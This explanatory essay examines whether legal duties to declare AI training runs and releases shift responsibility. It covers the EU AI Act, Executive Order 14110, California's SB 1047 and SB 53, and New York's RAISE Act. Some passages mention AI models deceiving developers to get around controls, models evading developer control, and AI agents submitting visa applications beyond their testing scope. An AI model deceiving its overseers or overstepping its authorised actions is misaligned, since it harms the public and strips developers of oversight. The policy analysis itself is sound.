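# Declaration duties for developers of high-capability AI, and whether they shift responsibility

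## What is a declaration duty, and what would count as shifting responsibility?

A declaration duty is a legal duty to tell a public authority or the public facts about how an artificial intelligence model was trained or about the finished model. Such duties are new. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California and New York each had a law of their own by the end of that year (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The legislative findings that open California's act, SB 53, include the claim that greater transparency can advance accountability (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). That may be true, but the claim needs testing, because a company can disclose a great deal without becoming answerable to anyone for what it does.

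### A company about to start training

Suppose a company has reserved tens of thousands of chips and will start a very large training run on Monday. In a training run, software feeds a model a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to improve its predictions. Most of the training happens in pre-training, which builds the model's general knowledge, and shorter rounds of fine-tuning follow.

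Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step on a pair of numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, with operations per second as the car's speed. Duties apply above a set amount of training compute, called the compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26 in Californian law. The company has budgeted 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is over both thresholds.

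The company knows this figure, at least approximately, before training starts, because booking that much hardware takes deliberate planning. European legislators relied on this point. *Recital 112*, a part of the preamble reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a developer can tell before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say the developer should make its estimate before the main pre-training run starts.

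The developer also knows a lot about its training runs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists facts about current and upcoming runs that developers could report to governments: the model's architecture, how the company collected and filtered the data, and the training objectives and techniques.

Before training, the company does not know what the model will be able to do. More compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, but particular abilities arrive less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models. According to the law-journal article, though, all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters, since a sum is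 either right or wrong. Either way, a company making a declaration before training can state the compute with some confidence but can only forecast the resulting capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore treats compute as a first filter. It supports using compute to trigger notification and closer scrutiny, but warns against using it alone to choose safeguards.

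On that Monday, outsiders know almost nothing. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use, meaning use only within the organisation that built the model, produces none of this information. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing starts.

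Internal use also matters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies developing them. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often run research on "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems write code or launch further training runs.

Much therefore depends on whether a duty attaches to training, internal use or release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but not mainly for evaluation. A frontier developer, by contrast, is anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or who has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The company in the example becomes a frontier developer on Monday, months before it has a product. If it and its affiliates also took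 in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has considerably more duties.

### Who decides, and who has to wait

People use "registration", "notification" and "licensing" loosely, sometimes for the same proposal. The three differ in who decides which legal class the model or developer belongs to, and in whether the developer may go ahead without an answer from the authority.

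| Instrument | Who decides the class? | May the developer proceed without an answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer, by applying a threshold in the law | Yes | EU AI Act, Article 52(1) |
| Registration | The developer, by applying the law's definition to itself | Usually, once it has made its entry | New York's RAISE Act |
| Attestation | The developer, by its own judgement of the model | Yes, on its own word | An early draft of California's SB 1047 |
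| Licence | The authority | No | Proposals for approval before training |
| Designation | The authority | Yes, but with the duties of the class | EU AI Act, Article 52(4) |

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the current text of the provision covering both notification and designation. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

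Submitting this argument is not an application for permission, and Article 52 does not require the developer to stop training while officials review it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument does not suspend the developer's duties, the developer must rebut the presumption, and safeguards it has built or plans to build are not grounds for exemption.

The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to report that it had crossed the threshold. In that case, the Commission counts the duties from when the model crossed the threshold, so the developer cannot postpone them by not reporting, and the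 Commission may also fine the developer.

A register only shows which companies the law covers. New York's act has one, but SB 53 does not. Kwon and Casper note that even New York's register will identify developers but not the systems they run internally.

In an attestation, a developer vouches for a judgement about its model, rather than reporting a number as it would in a notification. This commits the developer to more than a FLOP count does, because the judgement may turn out to be false. For example, the draft of SB 1047 summarised in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to determine, before it began training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. California's governor vetoed the final bill.

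Only a licence lets the authority refuse beforehand. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme in which the company and the regulator first consult, then prepare a plan for safe and secure training. Training begins once the plan is approved. During training, the regulator draws up the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that it meets them. The process ends with a final decision on certification.

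The gate could also apply at a different stage. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers gates on training, on the release of model weights and on access through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model hosted by the developer. A gate on release alone would not cover internal use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) adds that thieves may steal a model, or insiders may leak it, before release, which is an argument for licensing development too.

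The objections to licensing are mostly practical. Licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluating models before they reach the market. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that these would take months or years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on developers with fewer resources. It also finds many of these problems in the lighter alternatives of registration and disclosure.

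An authority's responsibility depends mainly on what it has done by the time training starts. A licensing authority has examined and approved a plan, so it can hardly deny any part in what follows. An authority that receives a notification has only a compute estimate and can decide what to do about it.

### Liability and accountability

Courts allocate responsibility under separate liability rules. Suppose a criminal uses the finished model to disable a hospital's computers, at a cost of $100 million. Under negligence, the hospital must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must still prove that the developer's model caused the harm, but it need not prove fault.

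Joint and several liability deals with a different problem, how to recover damages when more than one party is liable. If the developer and the software firm that built the hospital's assistant on the model are both liable, the hospital may recover the whole $100 million from either one. Whichever pays can then pursue the other for its share. The rule matters most when one of them cannot pay.

Declaration laws can leave all of this formally unchanged. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws such as those on liability. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 calls for policies and reports but imposes no downstream liability on developers. It is still unclear how a judge or jury might treat a filed document in an ordinary lawsuit.

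Accountability is broader and vaguer than liability. The standard account comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens regards an arrangement without possible consequences as merely the non-committal provision of information.

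Bovens traces the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I imposed something close to a declaration duty by requiring the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Royal agents assessed these possessions and listed them in the Domesday Books. William wanted the count partly for taxation and partly as a foundation for royal government. He also had the landowners swear fealty.

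Bovens wrote about officials and European institutions, so his definition needs some adjustment to fit private AI developers, but three of his points carry over well. First, consequences need not be fines; they can include a ruined reputation or a veto. Second, the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices cannot enforce anything, but they expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. Third, transparency alone is not enough, because publishing something does not put it before a particular forum that will scrutinise it. A safety report on a company's website may have no forum until a regulator, court or journalist takes it up.

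Accountability in Bovens's narrow sense concerns conduct that has already happened, whereas a declaration made just before a training run concerns conduct still to come. The declaration therefore cannot be a full account of the run, but it can record a statement to which a forum may later hold the developer. That prospect might make the developer more careful in advance, and Bovens allows that accountability works partly through prevention and anticipation.

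### Five tests

"Responsibility" covers the duty to act, the burden of proof, the obligation to pay, and blame. A law can shift one of these without shifting the others, so it helps to ask separately whether declaring changes each one.

1. What the developer must do next. A declaration might lead to a safety evaluation or tighter security, or it might lead to an acknowledgement of receipt.
2. What outsiders can learn and contest. An authority that receives a figure but has no means of questioning it has learned something and can contest nothing.
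3. Who must prove what in court. Having declared a danger might make it harder for a developer to deny that it foresaw the harm; having complied with the law might help its defence.
4. Who pays for risk or harm. Payment can come after an accident, as damages, or before one, as a surcharge: a fee, capital requirement or insurance premium that rises with the model's risk class.
5. Who can be sanctioned, and for what.

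Each test needs a fair comparison, which is easy to get wrong with the EU's rules. The developer of a model over the threshold has extra duties whether or not it sends the notice, so those duties shouldn't be counted as effects of declaring. A better comparison is with the same law minus the notice, where the developer would have to do the same evaluations but the Commission might never find out that it had to. Declaring therefore affects detection, which could matter a lot or very little depending on whether anyone uses the information.

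Responsibility can also shift from the developer to the government, which is probably not what the law's supporters had in mind. Once an authority has a notice on file and does nothing, a legislator can ask why, and the developer can reply that it told the government everything.

If the answer to all five questions is no, a declaration is only paperwork. The developer files the form and trains the model as it would have anyway. Officials store the form but cannot usefully challenge it. A victim later faces the same burden of proof as they would have without the declaration, and the same people bear the same costs.

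The sanctions test requires more than a penalty for failing to file, which almost any compulsory form carries. Adding a penalty for false statements helps ensure accuracy, but a developer that files on time, truthfully describes a serious danger and carries on would face neither penalty. The fifth answer is yes only if someone can face consequences for what the declaration reveals, whether the developer for its conduct or an official for ignoring it.

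## What must developers declare before or during training?

A company that starts a 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP training run has to notify only the European Commission, and only if it intends to offer the model in the EU. No US federal law requires it to announce the run. Under California's SB 53, the company becomes a frontier developer when the run starts, but it doesn't have to tell the state that training has begun. US requirements were broader in 2024, when a presidential order covered planned training runs. California's legislature also passed a bill that year whose duties would have begun before training, and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included a pre-training duty.

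| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (US, 2023) | A model above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Left to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison, for wilful refusal | Ended January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (US, 2024) | Similar, for activity under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security | The same | Never final |
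| AI Act, Article 52 (EU) | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | A model above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Before training starts | State attorney general | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed September 2024 |

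### The American reporting order

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected the runs and the model weights from intruders, who held the weights, and how the model performed in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

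The threshold of 10^26 operations was high for its time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount, and describes runs of 10^26 FLOP as larger than any that companies had yet carried out. The first reports from model developers would therefore have been mostly about plans. (Biden set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.)

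The cluster trigger, which complemented this, applied to machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips never sustain their theoretical maximum, but anyone who had reported a cluster of this size could plausibly complete a reportable run within a few months. The trigger's weakness was that it covered only clusters in a single data centre. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers were already learning to spread training over several sites.

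In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the bureau in any quarter when they were carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. Without the six-month look-ahead, a short run might have begun and ended between two reports. After receiving a notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

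The bureau expected at most 15 companies to cross the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had reported, that is roughly 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. Even at $200 an hour, each company's paperwork would have cost less than 0.1% of a $70 million run.

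The legal basis for the reporting duty was shaky, and no court settled whether it was valid. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about the industries on which national defence depends. The bureau already used that power for industrial surveys. It argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were safe and reliable. Opponents replied that Congress had written the Act to keep factories supplying the military, and that a standing duty to report safety tests on commercial software amounted to regulation.

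Some reporting took place. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers to report, especially on safety tests, and the bureau later mentioned a pilot survey it had run that year. Neither the White House nor the bureau published who had answered or what they had written, and the Act generally keeps such answers confidential. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

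There is no public evidence that a report under the order changed a training run, and Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop one. By the tests set out earlier, the order let the government learn somewhat more but placed almost no requirements on what developers did after reporting. It was also easy to undo, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

### Notification in the European Union

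The EU imposes its duty through legislation, and the duty applies to smaller training runs. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. Clark estimates that a training run of that size costs $7 million to $10 million.

Under Article 52, the developer's notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute estimate, and any argument that the model is an exception. The developer does not have to describe how it will protect the weights or what it expects the model to do. The Commission therefore learns less from the notice than the Commerce Department would have learned from its quarterly questions, but the Commission has much better means of following up.

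The substantive duties are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data for general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for the Act), and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

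The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed has to show by other means that it meets the same articles.

A signatory to the Code must finish its safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and then give the AI Office access to it. This document sets out how the company will identify, test for and limit severe risks. During training, the company runs lighter evaluations at points it has fixed beforehand, such as after a given amount of compute. Notifying the Commission therefore leads to a further duty with a deadline, though that duty comes from the Code rather than from the notice alone.

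Signatories make their fullest declaration later, in a Model Report that they send to the AI Office by the time they place the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report describes the model, records the evaluations and safeguards, includes reports from any outside evaluators, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. Officials can dispute that reasoning, but by then the company has finished most of the training and may have been using the model internally for months.

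Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers under Article 101. The grounds include breaching the Act's duties, giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, and refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Developers can be fined for failing to notify the Commission and for failing to assess the risks that the notice brought to light. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for developers with turnover above €500 million. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

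Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published any entries. If it has not, outsiders such as researchers and rivals cannot tell whether a company has notified the Commission, argued for an exemption or done neither.

The other gap is internal use, because the Act regulates models that a developer places on the EU market. Its preamble extends this to some internal uses, such as those essential to a service the developer sells, but exempts purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights in the Union. Harned gives the example of a company that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never offers it in Europe, and uses it to train a smaller "student" model that stays below the threshold and is nearly as capable. He adds that the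 Commission may still be able to treat the student model like one above the threshold, because the Act lets it classify models on grounds other than compute.

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 would have imposed the most demanding duties at the start of training. Legislators dropped the early draft's "positive safety determination", and the final bill mainly required preparations. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have explained how the company would test for and prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The company would then have had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general.

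Once the model was in use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign a compliance statement each year, assessing the harms the model could cause and whether the protocol was enough to prevent them. Earlier versions of the bill would have required the developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Amendments in August 2024 removed both the perjury penalty and the agency.

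After an accident, the attorney general could have compared the developer's plan from before training with a named executive's later claim that the developer had followed it. But the largest penalties would have applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million.

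Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. Both objections are to using compute and cost as proxies for danger. They would also apply to a simple notification requirement, although wrongly requiring a developer to notify does far less damage than wrongly requiring it to build a shutdown system.

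OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Developers of open models asked how they could promise to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded. A protocol written before training also has to cover dangers that may never appear, and it may miss some that emerge later.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, passed that September, kept the idea of a published safety document but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties tied to the start of training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. If that is how legislators choose, the declaration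 duties that become law will tend to be those that change companies' behaviour least.

### What the live proposals would add

Federal policy in the United States currently leans against compulsory filings before training. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November that would make a review by the National Security Agency compulsory, but also before release rather than before training.

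Several proposals would impose duties earlier in development. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three kinds of licence. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to apply for the first with a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

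The two compute thresholds are poorly matched. A facility at the 10^17 FLOP per second threshold would need 10^8 seconds, more than three years at full speed, to perform the 10^25 FLOP that triggers a training licence. The facility threshold is also a thousand times lower than the cluster threshold in Biden's order, and about a hundred leading chips from 2023 would cross it. A low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large run from many small facilities, but it would also cover many operators who have nothing to do with frontier models.

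ControlAI would combine the licences with prohibitions, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems. A developer that violated a prohibition could lose its licences, have to delete the model, or be prosecuted.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the training. This is a much deeper disclosure than a notification, because officials could test the materials instead of relying on the company's description. The definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could ask early. However, the prohibition applies to deployment,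 and releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, which would have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation at the end of November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he asks for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and for government power to block models that officials judge unsafe. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile, summarizes this part more fully. According to the column, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative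 process. Developers would share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it.

Amodei also raises the possibility of a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The wait would leave time for review between training runs, which faster research might otherwise eliminate. A report filed at the start of the wait would be far more useful than the same report filed as the next run began.

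The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He claims that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. Hot Air objects instead that the outside evaluators would come from organisations close to Anthropic. Both objections matter because a risk assessment changes little unless someone independent can reject it. Who would have that power under the proposal still has to be settled.

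Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants developers to report how much of their own research AI systems are doing, rather than report on a single training run. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), covers developers that have trained or started training a model at 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group followed with a framework on the subject in October, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

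Under the August design, these companies file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI borrows this schedule from the reports that listed companies send to the US securities regulator. The filings centre on figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a human reviews. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the systems replace, only supplement these figures. Most of the content stays confidential, but summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight are public.

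ARI's blueprint would penalise knowingly false statements and failure to keep records, protect companies that correct honest mistakes, and never punish a truthful disclosure by itself. A truthful filing could still lead to an examination, tighter reporting duties or new safety standards. It could perhaps also lead officials to use separate emergency powers to halt development for 72 hours, or longer with a court's approval. This approach gives up some deterrence in exchange for better information, which seems reasonable when the government currently knows so little about the subject.

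None of this is close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump remains president. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

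### Is it worth declaring this early?

The best argument for requiring developers to declare a training run at the start is that it gives authorities time to act. Until recently, as Belfield observes, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Because a run takes months, an authority that hears of it at the start can arrange for testers, ask about security while there is still time to improve it, and decide whether it needs to look more closely. Some of these measures lose most of their value if taken later, since better security won't recover weights that someone has already stolen.

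Belfield would increase the duty as the risk grows. Companies would first only notify, then submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, and eventually, perhaps, wait for approval, as companies already must for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies assess risks before an expensive run anyway and only a handful can afford one. That is true of sharing an assessment but less so of waiting for approval, because a slow regulator would keep very expensive hardware from its intended use.

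Early declaration also covers internal use. ARI argues that internally used models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. Their effects can also extend outside the developer. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. A notice that training had begun would not have prevented this, but officials would have known that the system existed and could have asked about it.

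However, developers' plans change. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. If the company had declared a start date, it would have missed that date for a good reason. Developers also abandon runs, restart them and add compute. A law that punished every departure from a declared plan would encourage vague plans or discourage delays like Anthropic's. Regular updates largely solve this problem, and both the Commerce Department's quarterly notices and ARI's filings on material changes would have allowed for them.

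Deciding how much to keep secret is harder, because the timing and size of a run are useful to competitors, and a government file describing how every leading developer guards its weights would attract foreign spies. Confidential filing protects the company, but the public can't tell whether officials read what they receive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public disclosure about the automation of AI research and would reserve only particularly sensitive details for the government, which is close to the reverse of ARI's default.

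Under Trump's voluntary review of finished models, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests borrowing from export controls, where the government publishes the technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but keeps its assessment methods classified. Applied to training, this would let anyone see which runs a company has to declare, while the details of each run stayed private. The public would still need some evidence that officials had acted on a declaration, and a list of notified models with the date of each notice would be a start.

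## What must developers declare before release?

The company in the example has finished training its model and wants to sell access to it. California requires it to publish a report on the model by the time of release. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require similar reports, and both will make the company register if its revenue exceeds $500 million. None of these states makes it wait for a response before releasing the model. The federal government has invited developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release, but they can decline.

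| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 FLOP; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | The developer's choice to take part |
| Content | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The same, plus owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus the auditor's report | Access to the model |
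| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; DIGIT, a new state office | The public; the state emergency agency; attorney general | National Security Agency and other agencies |
| Public or confidential | Framework and transparency report public, with redactions; the rest confidential | The same; list of registered developers public | The same as New York; audit report public, with redactions | Test classified |
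| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | The same as New York | None |
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT imposes the daily fine | Attorney general; the agency imposes the daily fine | Nobody |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | June 2026 |

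The three state laws share most of their wording, including the definition of "catastrophic risk", the danger that developers must report on. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

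The $100 million hospital attack described earlier falls below the property threshold, so it would count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Even then, it might fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model, because the definition covers cyberattacks only where no human meaningfully oversaw the model. A developer can therefore comply with all three laws without declaring anything about the harms its model is most likely to cause.

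### California

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the basic report contains the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but nothing about danger. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model.

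The company may publish the report at the moment of release, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object first. It also has some control over when it must publish a new report, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to need one.

The framework is the more demanding document. It covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A large frontier developer must follow the framework as well as publish it, and breaking it carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish. SB 53 comes closest to shifting responsibility here, because it lets the state enforce what was a voluntary promise.

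But the company writes its own framework, and SB 53 neither sets a minimum level of safeguards nor forbids the release of a model that the company itself considers dangerous. A commitment to "consider" test results is much easier to obey than a commitment to withhold a model that scores above a certain level, so the penalty gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the first. The company can also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. On a plain reading, it could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule the next day, and explain the change at the end of the month.

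Internal use does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The act doesn't set how many assessments the company must carry out or how thorough they should be. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, which gives the duty some content, but the company decides how much.

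The act also leaves unclear what the office does with the summaries. It requires the office to review incident reports and allows it to pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. It has no equivalent provisions for the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests and open only to staff with a specific need. The office receives the summaries but may not be a forum in Bovens's sense, because nobody has to question the company about them.

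What counts as a critical safety incident affects what the state can learn about a model before its release. A frontier developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights of the example company's model the week before release and had not yet hurt anyone, the company would probably not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is injured, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception can occur during internal use.

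The ban on false statements extends beyond the documents a frontier developer files, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. The state would not have to show that anyone relied on a statement or suffered harm. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone would not protect an executive who had ignored the company's own test results.

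Only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalty. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP with less than $500 million in revenue must publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no civil penalty for failing to do so. New York and Illinois have the same gap. The gap matters because a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it has much revenue.

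Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so someone injured by a model cannot collect it. Other legal claims remain open because the act leaves existing rights and remedies alone. SB 53 does give a claim to employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, who can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general. If the employee proves that the report contributed to the employer's action, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This shifts the burden of proof in an employment dispute, not in a case about harm. The provision also protects the people best placed to know that a published risk summary is untrue.

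### What New York removed and what it added

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. They brought the law close to SB 53.

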